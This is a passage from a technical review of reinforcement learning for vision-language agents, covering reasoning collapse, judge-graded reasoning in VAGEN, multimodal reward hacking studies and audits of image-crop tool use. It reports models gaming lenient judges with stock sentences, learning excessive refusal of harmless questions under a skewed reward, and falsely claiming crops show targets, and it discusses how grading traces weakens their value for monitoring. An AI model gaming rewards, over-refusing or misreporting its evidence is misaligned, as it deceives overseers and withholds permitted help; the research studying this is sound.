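A low score is therefore more informative than a high one. If traces for different boards are interchangeable, they cannot explain why the agent moves differently on those boards. Traces that are not interchangeable may still be false, or the agent may not use them.

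### Does shorter reasoning mean collapse?

Reasoning often gets shorter during training. RAGEN-2 reports that agents' output became shorter in all eight environments, by its own count, including navigation, robot control, drawing and two tests of spatial reasoning. It calls this a behavioural sign of template collapse.

The plots do not support that reading very well. They cover seven environments, because Sokoban appears twice, once with filtering and once without. Output became shorter in both Sokoban runs, although filtering is supposed to prevent the collapse. Reward variance, the proposed cause, had a correlation of only 0.12 with response length.

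In the earlier RAGEN experiments, Wang and colleagues measured the average number of reasoning tokens at three points in training. In the reversed version of the slot-machine game, the names of the arms suggest the wrong choice.

| Task | Start | Step 100 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot machine | 66 | 26 | 18 |
| Slot machine, reversed | 69 | 34 | 31 |
| Sokoban | 307 | 105 | 90 |

The agents wrote more in the reversed game than in the ordinary one, which suggests that they shortened their reasoning less where the task required more thought. Greater efficiency explains this better than a general decay of reasoning does.

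The success rates are consistent with this too. Wang and colleagues compared agents trained with and without reasoning. On slot machines with new names, the agent with reasoning succeeded 100% of the time and the agent without it 81%. With the reversed payoffs, they succeeded 68% and 56% of the time. In Sokoban, their success rates were almost equal (21.5% and 20.7%), and when the symbols on the board changed, the agent without reasoning did better (26% against 19%). If reasoning helped so little in Sokoban, the agent could write less of it without failing much more often.

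A less reassuring possibility is that the text contributed little because it was poor from the start, as in the game where the agent planned to push the target. Training would then have removed bad reasoning without producing good reasoning. The agent would write more efficiently, but its text would still not explain its moves.

Readers can't tell these possibilities apart from length alone, so a more useful plot would show length beside retrieval accuracy for the same traces. If length fell and retrieval accuracy held steady, the agent would have dropped words that did not distinguish one input from another. If both fell, it would also have dropped information that did distinguish them.

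The per-token estimate is less suitable for this comparison. Suppose an agent cuts a sentence from 20 tokens to 10 but keeps the one word that distinguishes left from right. The estimate doubles from 0.05 to 0.1 bits per token, although the sentence contains the same information about the board.

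## Reasoning written to satisfy the judge that grades it

A reward for success alone leaves much of an agent's text unconstrained, so the natural remedy is to reward accurate text as well. Even in a simulator that records every object's position, this requires a judge to decide whether the agent's ordinary-language sentences match the true state. Training then favours whatever that judge accepts, which may include sentences that have little to do with the picture.

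### Paying for descriptions and predictions

In VAGEN, Wang and colleagues reward two parts of the agent's text on every turn, the description of the present state and the prediction of the next one:

reasoning reward = 0.5 × (match between description and present state) + 0.5 × (match between prediction and next state)

With a yes-or-no judge, each match scores 1 or 0, so the reward for a turn can be at most 1. The plan between the description and the prediction adds nothing to the reward.

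Wang and colleagues first measured the match with CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image. CLIP was not sensitive enough to fine spatial detail, so the rewards were unreliable. Two Sokoban boards can contain the same objects and differ only in whether the box is to the left or right of the player, and the reward must reflect that difference.

They replaced CLIP with GPT-4.1 nano, a small language model from OpenAI. This judge receives the agent's sentence and a list of facts from the simulator, such as that the target is above the player and in the same column, and answers yes or no without seeing the picture.

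The agent earns 10 for reaching the goal in FrozenLake. A game has at most three turns, so the reasoning reward can add at most 3. It would matter more in longer games. An agent that earned 0.5 per turn for a stock sentence would collect 5 over ten turns, half the reward for success, even if it never reached the goal.

### What the FrozenLake judge accepts

The judge's instructions for FrozenLake predictions are lenient in some places and confusing in others. A prediction has to mention the goal and its direction from the player. But if the player is at the goal in the true next state, the prediction is automatically correct, so every prediction on a winning turn earns 0.5, even if it is nonsense.

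Late in training, the agent wrote "The player will be at the position of the gift" for two different boards. This sentence passes on any winning turn. On other turns it should fail, because it gives no direction. However, the judge's instructions end with the rule "If player at goal -> YES" and do not specify whether this means the player's true position or the predicted one. A small model could easily apply the rule to the prediction and pass the sentence every time. The instructions also give "player is right to the target" as an example of a sentence without a direction, although it seems to contain one.

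A win needs five moves and each turn allows three, so winning takes at least two turns. In a two-turn win, an agent that always predicts success earns 0.5 for its predictions under a strict reading and 1 under the loose one. An agent that predicts both states correctly earns 1 under either reading, so only the strict reading gives an agent some reason to predict accurately.

Wang and colleagues report that agents learned generic responses that reliably satisfied the judge, citing the sentence about the gift as an example. They do not show the judge's verdicts, so it is unclear which reading of the sentence the judge accepted.

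The judging in the other games has gaps too. In a worked example for the Sokoban judge, the box is above and to the right of the player, and "above" alone counts as correct. So when two objects are in different rows and columns, two of the four direction words are correct, and a random guess passes half the time.

In navigation, the judge accepts a combined direction if it includes the correct one, and it counts "forward" as "ahead". It therefore accepts "forward-right" for an object straight ahead or one on the right. In one late example, the agent wrote that it needed to move forward-right to a trash can that was straight ahead, which the judge would probably accept. The agent may have learned to hedge, although moving diagonally can also be a sensible way to approach an object.

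Similar loopholes have appeared in the training of much larger models. In pilot experiments for *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), a model trained for more than 500 iterations began to answer a counting question with "a correct number between 0 and 10". Some language-model judges gave this answer a high reward. It is true whenever the count is in that range, and the model can write it without looking at the image.

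### Giving each turn its own credit

Wang and colleagues combined the judge's reward with a new way of assigning credit. PPO normally computes advantages with generalised advantage estimation (GAE). In the basic version of VAGEN, the whole game's reward arrives at the last token and GAE carries it back through all the earlier ones, so a good description on the first turn may get little credit.

Their Bi-Level GAE works in two stages, first over turns and then over tokens:

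1. Add up the rewards for each turn t, including those for reasoning, format and the task. Call the sum r(t).
2. Compare it with the critic's predictions: δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t+1) − V(t). Here V(t) is the reward that the critic expects from turn t onwards, and γ discounts later rewards.
3. Starting from the last turn, calculate each turn's advantage: A(t) = δ(t) + γλA(t+1). The number λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much credit flows back from later turns.
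4. Add A(t) to the advantage of the last token in that turn's text, then carry it back through the turn's other tokens. The only other reward at this stage is the KL penalty.

Suppose a game has two turns and the only rewards come from the judge, which gives 0.5 to the sentence on the first turn and 0 to the one on the second. The critic's estimate of the remaining reward is 0.5 at the first turn and 0.25 at the second. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.5, the second turn has an advantage of 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. For the first turn, δ is 0.5 + 0.25 − 0.5 = 0.25, and the advantage is 0.25 + 0.5 × (−0.25) = 0.125. Training therefore reinforces the sentence that passed and makes the one that failed less likely.

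If the whole 0.5 arrived at the end instead, and the critic had predicted 0.5 throughout, every advantage would be zero and the agent would learn nothing about which sentence had earned the reward.

Finer credit therefore helps the agent learn faster which sentences the judge accepts. This speeds up learning to be accurate if the judge accepts only accurate sentences, but it also speeds up learning any stock sentence that the judge accepts. Wang and colleagues saw reward hacking particularly in agents trained with Bi-Level GAE and call the method a double-edged sword. They do not report how often the hacking occurred with and without the method, so the comparison rests on their reading of the agents' replies.

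### More hacking and more success

Despite the hacking, the full method won more games than the basic version, with the largest gain in Sokoban. In the robot task, the two versions had similar success during training, but the full method did better on the test set. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign of better generalisation.

When Liu and colleagues ran both versions themselves, the additions again raised success, from 0.43 to 0.54 in FrozenLake and from 0.72 to 0.94 in the robot task.

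These comparisons add the judge's reward and Bi-Level GAE at the same time. From separate training curves, Wang and colleagues conclude that the judge's reward on its own helped consistently, while Bi-Level GAE gave large but inconsistent gains. When they added Bi-Level GAE to agents that reasoned freely, success rose from 0.39 to 0.62 on one task and stayed at 0.43 in Sokoban.

The gains also depend on keeping the extra reward modest. Liu and colleagues tested a different extra reward that uses no outside judge. The model reads two successive descriptions of the state and scores how likely each action is to have caused the change. The agent gets more reward when the action it took scores highest. At a weight of 0.05, this made almost no difference. At 0.5, the agent became good at making its transitions easy to explain and the extra reward quickly reached its ceiling, but Sokoban success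 was only 0.29, compared with 0.58 at a better weight.

Letting the model see the earlier actions also undermined this reward, because the model could copy the answer instead of inferring it. Its Sokoban success rate was 0.39, slightly below the basic VAGEN agent's 0.41.

### Scoring relations instead of sentences

Wang and colleagues' repair takes the final verdict away from the language model. The model only converts the agent's text into a structured list of objects and relations, and a program compares the list with the true state. The program calculates an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of stated relations that are true) and recall (the share of true relations that the agent stated):

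F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The program also tracks the agent's most frequent sentences. In Sokoban, it deducts 0.1 for any of these sentences with an F1 below 0.7. It doesn't penalize accurate ones, so the agent can keep a useful shorthand.

Suppose the true state contains three relations: player to box, player to target and box to target. If the description reward is 0.5 times F1, the agent earns the following amounts.

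| What the agent states | F1 | Reward for a new sentence | Reward for a stock sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three relations, two correct | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Two relations, both correct | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| One relation, correct | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| One relation, wrong | 0 | 0 | −0.10 |

This is a clear improvement on the yes-or-no judge, since an empty prediction no longer passes and a vague one gets a lower reward. Leaving out a relation also scores better than guessing it wrongly. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026), which trains models to check images, supports the same principle. Its models marked errors with boxes that a program could compare with the right answer, and these boxes resisted reward hacking better than written explanations did.

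The penalty may be too small to discourage stock sentences, since one with two of three relations right still earns 0.23. The program checks for repeated sentences, so an agent can also avoid the penalty by rewording the same mistake. Low-entropy collapse could then turn into template collapse, which is harder to notice.

The simulator's facts about Sokoban cover the player, the boxes and the targets, but not the walls. An agent could earn full marks for its description and then push the box against a wall it never mentioned. Outside a simulator, there may be no list of true positions to check the description against.

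Most importantly, F1 measures whether the text is true, not whether the agent uses it to choose its moves.

Wang and colleagues report no before-and-after figures for the repair. They give its settings for Sokoban, but their clearest examples of hacking come from FrozenLake, so it is hard to tell how well the repair works where it was most needed.

Other developers make the reasoning reward depend on the result. *SAIL-RL* (2025) multiplies the scores for reasoning and for the answer, so good reasoning gets no reward if the answer is wrong. *Multimodal Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Verifier for AI Agents* (2025) similarly rewards intermediate steps only when the outcome is correct. *SophiaVL-R1* (2025) gives the judge's score less weight when it seems untrustworthy and as training goes on.

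Rewarding reasoning only when the agent completes the task stops it from earning reward for its sentences while failing. This would not fix the FrozenLake prediction, because "The player will be at the position of the gift" is true exactly when the agent wins. It would also withhold reward for accurate descriptions in games that the agent loses.

### How much damage a flawed reward can do

VAGEN reports examples of hacking but not how often it occurs. Other experiments have measured how far reward and performance can diverge. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), GRPO raised the share of answers that a faulty verifier accepted from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five runs showed this pattern after only 320 sampled responses each. The starting model already exploited the verifier in 56% of its answers, so training mainly had to amplify existing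 behavior.

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a nut-assembly task in which a vision-language model judged whether the robot had succeeded. The model often signaled success too early. The rewards it gave rose during training, but the robot never completed the task.

The broadest study of vision-language models is a July 2026 preprint by Yao, Wang and colleagues. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* defines reward hacking as a mismatch in which the training reward can improve without a proportional improvement in the real objective. The team trained Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. A 235-billion-parameter model from the same family then judged whether each response was an instance of reward hacking, such as a refusal of a harmless question or a generic answer.

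They used GRPO to compare three rewards. The simplest depends only on whether the model's choice to refuse or answer matches the risk label. They call this an outcome-only reward, but it doesn't measure whether an answer is correct. The second also rewards words shared with a reference answer. The third adds a reward for words from a list of things in the image and a penalty for words that appear in neither the list nor the reference.

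| Model size | Refuse or answer only | With reference answer | With image keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

The table gives the share of responses that the judge classed as hacking. On a test that included ambiguous questions, the highest rate was 48.1%.

The simplest reward encourages excessive refusal because it gives risky questions twice the weight of harmless ones. Refusing a risky question earns 3 and answering it loses 3, while answering a harmless question earns 1.5 and refusing it loses 1.5. If the model assigns probability p to a question being risky, the expected reward for refusing exceeds that for answering by 6p − 3(1 − p), or 9p − 3. Refusing therefore has the higher expected reward whenever p is above one third, even if the question is probably harmless.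 A penalty of 0.01 per word further favors short refusals.

Larger models hacked less often, but with the simplest reward, 54.9% of the 32B model's responses were still worse than those it gave before reinforcement learning. Yao and colleagues also looked at responses that the training reward scored higher than those from before reinforcement learning. In several settings, hacking was more common in this group than overall, so the reward was favouring hacked responses.

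Adding image keywords made the results slightly worse at every size. An agent can collect this reward by naming objects without reasoning about them. On questions about charts, Yao and colleagues instead used a vision-language model to check whether each response matched the image, and hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that only reliable visual checks help.

That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The keyword check and the model judge were used on different tasks. The same model judged the chart responses during training and measured hacking afterwards, so lower measured hacking could partly mean that the responses suited that judge. The changes are also small, since an increase from 25.5% to 27.7% on 320 test questions is about seven responses.

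A separate stress test compared the training algorithms GRPO, RLOO and DAPO. RLOO compares each response with the average of the others in its group, and DAPO is a variant of GRPO with different clipping. The deliberately absurd reward gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and subtracted 1 point for most other responses. Hacking rates were 48–53% with GRPO and 67–68% with RLOO. With DAPO, the rate fell from 67.2% for the 2B model to 45.5% for the 8B model.

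Yao and colleagues recommend GRPO when a reward may be unreliable. But GRPO was also the slowest to reach a high reward, so it may have looked safer because it had learned less reward hacking by the time training stopped. Yao and colleagues think RLOO hacked more because its precise advantages pass on the extreme reward efficiently. This fits the suspicion that Bi-Level GAE makes a flawed judge easier to exploit.

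The models in this study answered single questions instead of acting over several turns, and the judge graded their responses, not a reasoning trace followed by an action. The rates are therefore good evidence that vision-language models exploit weak rewards, but they do not show how often a graded agent like VAGEN's writes empty reasoning.

### What grading does to the trace as evidence

When a judge rewards accurate descriptions of the board, the agent has a reason to write them even if it doesn't need them to choose a move. An accurate description is therefore weaker evidence that the agent needed it than it would be without grading, even if the judge makes no mistakes.

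Suppose 90% of agents that rely on their descriptions of the board describe it accurately, because they would lose otherwise. Suppose also that when descriptions aren't graded, only 30% of agents that ignore them describe the board accurately. An agent that relies on its description is then three times as likely to give an accurate one. If grading raises the 30% to 85%, the ratio falls to about 1.06, and an accurate description is almost no evidence that the agent uses it.

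Grading an agent's description of the board against the true position can hide a mistake, because the agent might misread the board when choosing its move but earn its reward by writing down the correct position.

How much training weakens a trace as evidence probably depends on how directly the reward targets the trace's content. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) points out that outcome rewards put no pressure on the trace itself, while length penalties put pressure only on its length. VAGEN targets the trace more directly because it rewards particular content.

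Some companies avoid grading reasoning traces. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded them while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss in how useful the traces were for monitoring, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects enough pressure to make traces less useful and aims not to grade them. A small amount of accidental grading may therefore do little harm, but this offers only limited reassurance about a reward that an agent receives on every turn.

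There is also a good case for grading the reasoning. The full VAGEN agents solved more tasks, and leaving text ungraded does not keep it informative. The card-playing agents' thoughts collapsed when only their actions earned rewards, and VAGEN's agents settled into stock phrases with or without the judge. *Multimodal Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Verifier for AI Agents* reports that models can drift into fluent text with no basis in the image unless training explicitly checks the text. A robot's operator may find a true description more useful than an empty one, even if the true one was graded.

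One compromise, used in VAGEN, is to grade the description but not the plan. The separation is incomplete because Bi-Level GAE spreads a turn's advantage over all its tokens. If the description passes, training also reinforces the plan in the same turn, whatever that plan contains.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends that researchers who use traces as evidence test whether changing the trace changes the answer. For VAGEN, they could alter the same descriptions in agents trained with and without the judge's reward, then compare how often the agents' moves change. If the graded agents changed their moves just as often, grading would have made their text more accurate without weakening its effect on their actions.

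## Image tools that are called but not used

Some vision-language models, such as DeepEyes, can zoom in on part of a picture and continue reasoning with the enlarged crop in view. Researchers call this "thinking with images". Suppose the question is what a glove is made of, and the glove takes up a tiny part of a large photograph. If the transcript contains a close-up of the glove followed by the answer "rubber", the close-up looks like the evidence for the answer. Readers can check the close-up at a glance, so it is more persuasive than a written claim that the model looked.

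But the model still has the whole photograph, and it may have produced the answer "rubber" before it called the crop tool. The answer depends on the crop only if a different crop could have changed it. Researchers can test this by changing the crop that the tool returns.

### Three routes from the picture to the answer

The most detailed test is *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, August 2026), a causal audit by a different team from the one behind VAGEN. It covers six openly available models. DeepEyes, Pixel Reasoner, Mini-o3 and Thyme are based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and the other two are Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B. Thyme crops images by writing Python code, and the others use a fixed crop tool. The questions come from five benchmarks that depend on small details: V*, the 4K-image and 8K-image versions of HR-Bench, VisualProbe and MME-RealWorld-Lite.

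Wang and colleagues describe each rollout with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows connect causes to effects. The picture and the question can affect the answer by three routes:

- **Directly.** The model reads the answer from the original picture.
- **Through the crop.** The model's call determines which crop the tool returns, and the content of the crop affects the answer.
- **Through the call alone.** Making the call shifts the answer, whatever the tool returns. For example, a model that has just written that it will zoom in on a rubber glove may become more confident that the glove is rubber.

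A crop is evidence for the answer only if the tool call affects the answer through that crop. When a model makes several calls, each crop can also affect the next call. Wang and colleagues therefore intervened at three levels. They removed the tool, replaced every crop in a rollout, and replaced a single crop while keeping everything before it the same.

### Removing the tool and spoiling the crops

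To measure the effect of having the tool, Wang and colleagues ran each model with its usual tool prompt and again with a prompt that offered no tool. They then restored the tool but replaced each crop with a crop of the same shape from a random place in the image. The table shows accuracy on the 191 questions in V*.

| Model | No tool | Real crops | Random crops | Random-crop rollouts that reached the call limit |
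|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | 0% |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% | 0% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% | 50.3% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% | 59.2% |

The tool's effect varied a lot. DeepEyes gained nothing from the tool on any of the five benchmarks and lost up to 1.4 points. Mini-o3 gained 21.3 points on VisualProbe, the largest improvement in the audit, while Qwen3-VL-8B lost 3.7 points on MME-RealWorld-Lite.

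Random crops made almost no difference to DeepEyes, whose score rose by 0.5 points, or one question. In a related test with the glove question, DeepEyes suggested rubber before it zoomed in. The tool then returned random noise, but DeepEyes still wrote that the glove had "a smooth, pliable texture" and answered "rubber".

Thyme also lost very little with random crops, but it averaged only 0.1 calls per question, so there were few crops to replace. It kept two points of its three-point gain, so much of that gain may have come from the change of prompt.

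Mini-o3's accuracy fell by 64.2 points. It often detected that a crop didn't match its request and tried again, averaging 9.1 calls per question instead of 2.1. Some of the drop came from missing answers, because a rollout that exceeded the 12-call limit without answering counted as wrong.

To measure how much of the drop in accuracy came from missing answers, Wang and colleagues repeated the test and told the models to answer immediately when they reached the limit. Mini-o3's accuracy rose from 23.6% to 36.6%, Qwen3-VL-4B's from 38.2% to 69.6% and Qwen3-VL-8B's from 30.4% to 73.0%. Missing answers explain about a fifth of Mini-o3's drop and roughly two thirds of the drop for the Qwen3-VL models.

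Mini-o3 scored 82.3% with no tool, so real crops appear to have added about 5.5 points. With random crops and a forced answer, it still scored 51.2 points below normal. Most of that remaining drop must come from the wrong crops misleading or distracting the model, rather than from losing the real ones. The test is good evidence that Mini-o3 responds to what the tool returns, but it greatly overstates how much the model needs the tool.

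The type of replacement image also affected the score. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 61.8% when the tool returned black images, about twice its score with random crops. In one printed reply, it treated the black image as a technical fault and went back to the original picture. An irrelevant crop of the same photograph is probably harder to recognise as a fault.

### Visual Evidence Gain

Random crops can change everything that follows in a rollout, so this test cannot isolate the contribution of a single crop. Wang and colleagues developed a measure called Visual Evidence Gain (VEG) for this purpose. For a multiple-choice question, it works as follows:

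1. Stop the model just before a call, add the marker that opens an answer and read the probability of each option. The gap is the probability of the right option minus that of the strongest wrong one.
2. Add the call and the real crop, then measure the gap again.
3. Replace the real crop with one of the same shape from elsewhere in the picture and measure the gap once more. Repeat this with three such crops and take the average.

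VEG = (gap after real crop − gap before) − (gap after irrelevant crop − gap before)

The model's text is the same in both versions, so the effect of making the call cancels out. Suppose that before the call the model gives "rubber" a probability of 0.5 and "leather" 0.3, a gap of 0.2. The gap rises to 0.85 after a close-up of the glove and to 0.5 after a close-up of a wall. The gains are 0.65 and 0.3, and the VEG is the difference between them, 0.35.

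For DeepEyes on V*, the real crop widened the gap by 0.412 on average, and an irrelevant crop widened it by 0.359. Only the difference, 0.053, was due to what the crop showed. Some of the other 87% of the increase may come from when the gap was measured, since DeepEyes normally answers after a crop and its probabilities may be less settled before one.

| Model | Gain after real crop | Gain after irrelevant crop | VEG | Calls with VEG within 0.01 of zero |
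|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 0.412 | 0.359 | 0.053 | 81% |
| Mini-o3 | 0.113 | 0.051 | 0.063 | 29% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.200 | 0.001 | 0.198 | 56% |

DeepEyes and Mini-o3 have almost the same average VEG, although random crops hardly affected DeepEyes and badly damaged Mini-o3. The difference arises because most DeepEyes crops changed nothing, while most Mini-o3 crops changed something, for better or worse (last column). Mini-o3's average VEG fell from 0.104 on the first call to 0.011 from the fourth call onwards, and about a fifth of those late calls did clear harm.

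Wang and colleagues call DeepEyes "structurally inactive". That description is slightly too strong for V*, where 13% of its calls had a VEG above 0.1 or below −0.1. It fits HR-Bench 4K better, where 87% of the calls had almost no effect and the average VEG was −0.011.

Qwen3-VL-8B often called the tool when it hardly needed to. In 64% of its calls, the gap was already above 0.95, so a crop could add very little. In the remaining calls, VEG averaged 0.55, so the crops had a large effect when the model was unsure. Crops could also do harm, since VEG averaged −0.20 in rollouts that ended with a wrong answer.

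### Where the accuracy gain comes from

Wang and colleagues then sorted the V* rollouts of four models into groups:

- **No call:** the model answered without using the tool.
- **Calling without looking:** the gap was above 0.95 before the first call, or no crop had a VEG of at least 0.01.
- **Looking without planning:** a crop helped, but the model kept calling after the gap had passed 0.95, or reached the call limit.
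- **Calibrated:** a crop helped, and neither planning problem occurred.

| Model | No call | Calling without looking | Looking without planning | Calibrated | Accuracy gain from tool | Part from calibrated rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 19.4% | 72.8% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0 points | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 13.1% | 58.6% | 4.2% | 24.1% | +4.4 points | +3.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.2% | 70.7% | 3.1% | 20.9% | +6.9 points | +7.6 |
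| Mini-o3 | 10.5% | 34.6% | 9.9% | 45.0% | +5.5 points | +3.3 |

In all three models that benefited from the tool, the calibrated rollouts, a minority, produced most of the gain. The same was true of the two models that gained on HR-Bench 4K. Wang and colleagues speak of an illusion because a higher score suggests that the model generally uses its crops well, but in most rollouts it does not.

The models' text gives some independent support for the grouping. The reasoning before the crop already stated the final answer in about 58% of the rollouts that called the tool without looking, compared with 28% of calibrated rollouts.

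The accuracy gain from tool use is much more concentrated in some models than in others. In Qwen3-VL-8B, about a fifth of the rollouts produced more than the whole net gain. In Mini-o3, 45% of the rollouts produced 60% of the gain, and even when the model called the tool without using the result, its accuracy was 5.5 points higher than on the same questions without the tool. Wang and colleagues say such gains arise because the answers with and without the tool come from separate rollouts.

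Some of the concentration also follows from the definitions. A rollout counts as calibrated only if a crop moved the model towards the right answer, so we should expect the tool to raise accuracy in that group.

The name "calling without looking" is also misleading for some rollouts. If a model's only crop pushed it strongly towards a wrong answer, the VEG would be negative and the rollout would fall into this group, even though the model had used the crop. If the model was already confident, the crop may have confirmed its answer. Qwen3-VL-8B has 70.7% of its rollouts in this group, yet random crops made it call the tool about six times as often as usual. The group is better described as rollouts whose crops did not help. The name does fit DeepEyes well, since it changed neither its answers nor its calls when the crops were wrong.

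### What the crop shows and what the model reports

A simpler check is whether the crop contains the right object. *CodeV* (Hou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4o the crops that models had made when they answered V* questions correctly. GPT-4o found an object from the question in at least one crop for 57% of DeepEyes' correct answers and 43% of Pixel Reasoner's. In the other cases, the model must have used the full picture or guessed.

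Hou and colleagues also masked the crops, replaced them with noise or random crops, or removed them. DeepEyes changed its answer on about 5% of questions, Pixel Reasoner on 1–4%, and their own model, CodeV, on 8–10%. The models differed much more in the steps before the answer. CodeV changed its reasoning in 79–90% of cases and its next tool calls in 24–51%, while DeepEyes almost never changed its next call. CodeV therefore reacts to its crops, though it usually reaches the same answer through different reasoning.

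A model can react to a crop and still misread it. In *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (November 2026), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues replaced each model's first crop with one that was either centred on the target or did not contain it. They then checked whether the model's next piece of reasoning correctly stated if the target was there. FaithTwI is the model they trained.

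| Model | Denied a visible target | Claimed to see an absent target | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 1.6% | 98.8% | 50.0% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 2.3% | 56.9% | 70.8% |
| CodeV | 87.9% | 0.7% | 55.2% |
| FaithTwI | 8.7% | 2.2% | 94.5% |

DeepEyes answered that the target was visible almost every time, so it did no better than a program that always answers yes. CodeV usually answered that the target was absent when it was in the middle of the crop. Its training reward for producing crops that contained the right object did not depend on whether it described them correctly.

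The test covers what a model writes about its crop. A model can describe the crop falsely and still answer correctly, because it may be describing the full picture, where the target is visible. This is still a serious problem for someone reading the transcript, because the model presents the crop as confirmation when the crop shows something else.

Zhao and colleagues also repeated DeepEyes' training and ran the test at successive checkpoints. When the target was missing from the crop, the model reported it as visible 51.7% of the time at the start of training and every time by the end. Over the same period, its V* accuracy without the tool, using only the full picture, rose from 71.9% to 83.3%.

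### How much of the improvement needs the tool?

In February 2026, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, measured this kind of improvement directly. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B with GRPO and a crop tool, rewarding only right answers. At each of 21 checkpoints, they tested the models on six benchmarks with and without the tool. They divided the improvement like this:

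change in accuracy with tool = change in accuracy without tool + change in the tool's advantage

If accuracy rises from 50% to 65% with the tool and from 50% to 61% without it, then 11 of the 15 points would have appeared anyway, and the tool accounts for 4.

Over the course of training, the tool accounted for 30% of the total change in accuracy for Qwen2.5-VL and 22% for Qwen3-VL, counting the size of each change but not its direction. For Qwen3-VL, the tool's contribution was negative, because the model improved faster without the tool than with it. When tested without the tool, versions trained without access to it were about as accurate as versions trained with it (64.4% and 63.6% for Qwen2.5-VL, 67.8% and 68.1% for Qwen3-VL).

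Ma and colleagues also separated the questions where a tool call turned a wrong answer into a right one from those where it did the reverse. Training steadily reduced the harm from having the tool available, but the number of corrected answers levelled off or fell. They conclude that the models learned to avoid being harmed by the tool but did not master it.

An inspection of Qwen2.5-VL's errors covered questions that the model could not answer without the tool, either before or after training, and still got wrong with it available. The model had called the tool in 99 of these cases. The crop was in the wrong place in 52 of them. In 37, the crop was good enough for a person to answer from, but the model answered wrongly. The remaining 10 were hard even with the right crop. In another 100 cases, the model had not called the tool, and it should have done so in 82.

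The same study also found evidence of proper tool use. When a call corrected an answer that Qwen3-VL would otherwise have got wrong, both the human judges and Gemini 3 Pro found the crop sensible in 93% of cases, compared with 63% for Qwen2.5-VL. A minority of calls can therefore give the model useful visual information, which agrees with the audit's findings about calibrated rollouts.

In *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels*, Shao, Yang and colleagues (August 2026) trained a model that made the usual tool calls but received a note that the image had been skipped instead of the cropped image. After supervised fine-tuning on 65,000 examples, it averaged 71.2% on six benchmarks, compared with 69.8% for a matched model that received real crops. Shao and colleagues conclude that the useful part of a tool call is its text, in which the model writes what it is looking for and where.

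In a smaller experiment, they removed parts of this text from the training examples. Removing the reasoning lowered average accuracy by 11.3 points, and removing the code that specified the coordinates lowered it by 6.8. They also gave Gemini 3 Flash 1,000 of the training questions, and it answered 73.1% correctly from the text of the call and 73.5% from the image. The text comes from training examples about the picture and can convey what the picture shows, which makes the similar scores less surprising.

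Before this training, the base model averaged 73.9% on the same six benchmarks when it answered directly. Neither kind of training beat that, which makes the main comparison harder to interpret because there was no overall gain to attribute to the crops or the text. Shao and colleagues also used only one base model and one random seed. Their experiment shows that these models did not need crops, but crops might matter more to a model that had learned to benefit from them.

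### Why models stop calling the tool

Some models stop using their tools altogether. *PyVision-RL* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this interaction collapse, in which a model learns during reinforcement learning to make fewer tool calls and reason over fewer turns. DeepEyes had done something similar when its developers removed the bonus for zooming.

*Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) gives a clear example, in which a version of Mini-o3 that could already crop images was trained with GRPO on 1,200 questions about spatial relations. Its accuracy rose while its tool use vanished. A similar collapse occurred with 6,000 questions, so the small training set was not the cause.

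The proposed explanation is that a rollout with a tool has more chances to go wrong. The model has to choose a region, process the crop and combine it with everything else, whereas a direct answer is one short step. Suppose that in a group of eight rollouts, two of the four that use the tool succeed, and three of the four that answer directly succeed. GRPO gives each success an advantage of about +0.77 and each failure about −1.29. The advantages add up to about −1.0 for the tool rollouts and +1.0 for the direct ones, so training makes tool calls less likely. Hou and colleagues saw this happen with their base model. Its rollouts with code were less accurate on average than its direct answers, and it soon went back to reasoning only in text.

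*DR-MMSearchAgent* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) proposes two other causes in agents that search for information. The reward often arrives only at the last token, so the advantage does not distinguish rollouts that explored from those that did not. The agent's context also fills with redundant material, which makes useful results harder to absorb.

The returned images may also contribute. Shao and colleagues continued their experiment with reinforcement learning under matched settings. The model that received real crops had stopped calling the tool by step 300. The model that received only text notes nearly stopped around step 200 but later called the tool on about 75% of questions.

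Interaction collapse does no harm when a model can answer from the full picture. A direct answer then takes less compute, and its transcript contains no crop that could mislead a reader. But collapse is harmful when the answer depends on small details. In one FaithTwI experiment, tool use fell below 1%, and accuracy on HR-Bench 8K was 71.5%, compared with 77.3% for the version that kept using the tool.

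### Training models to use their crops

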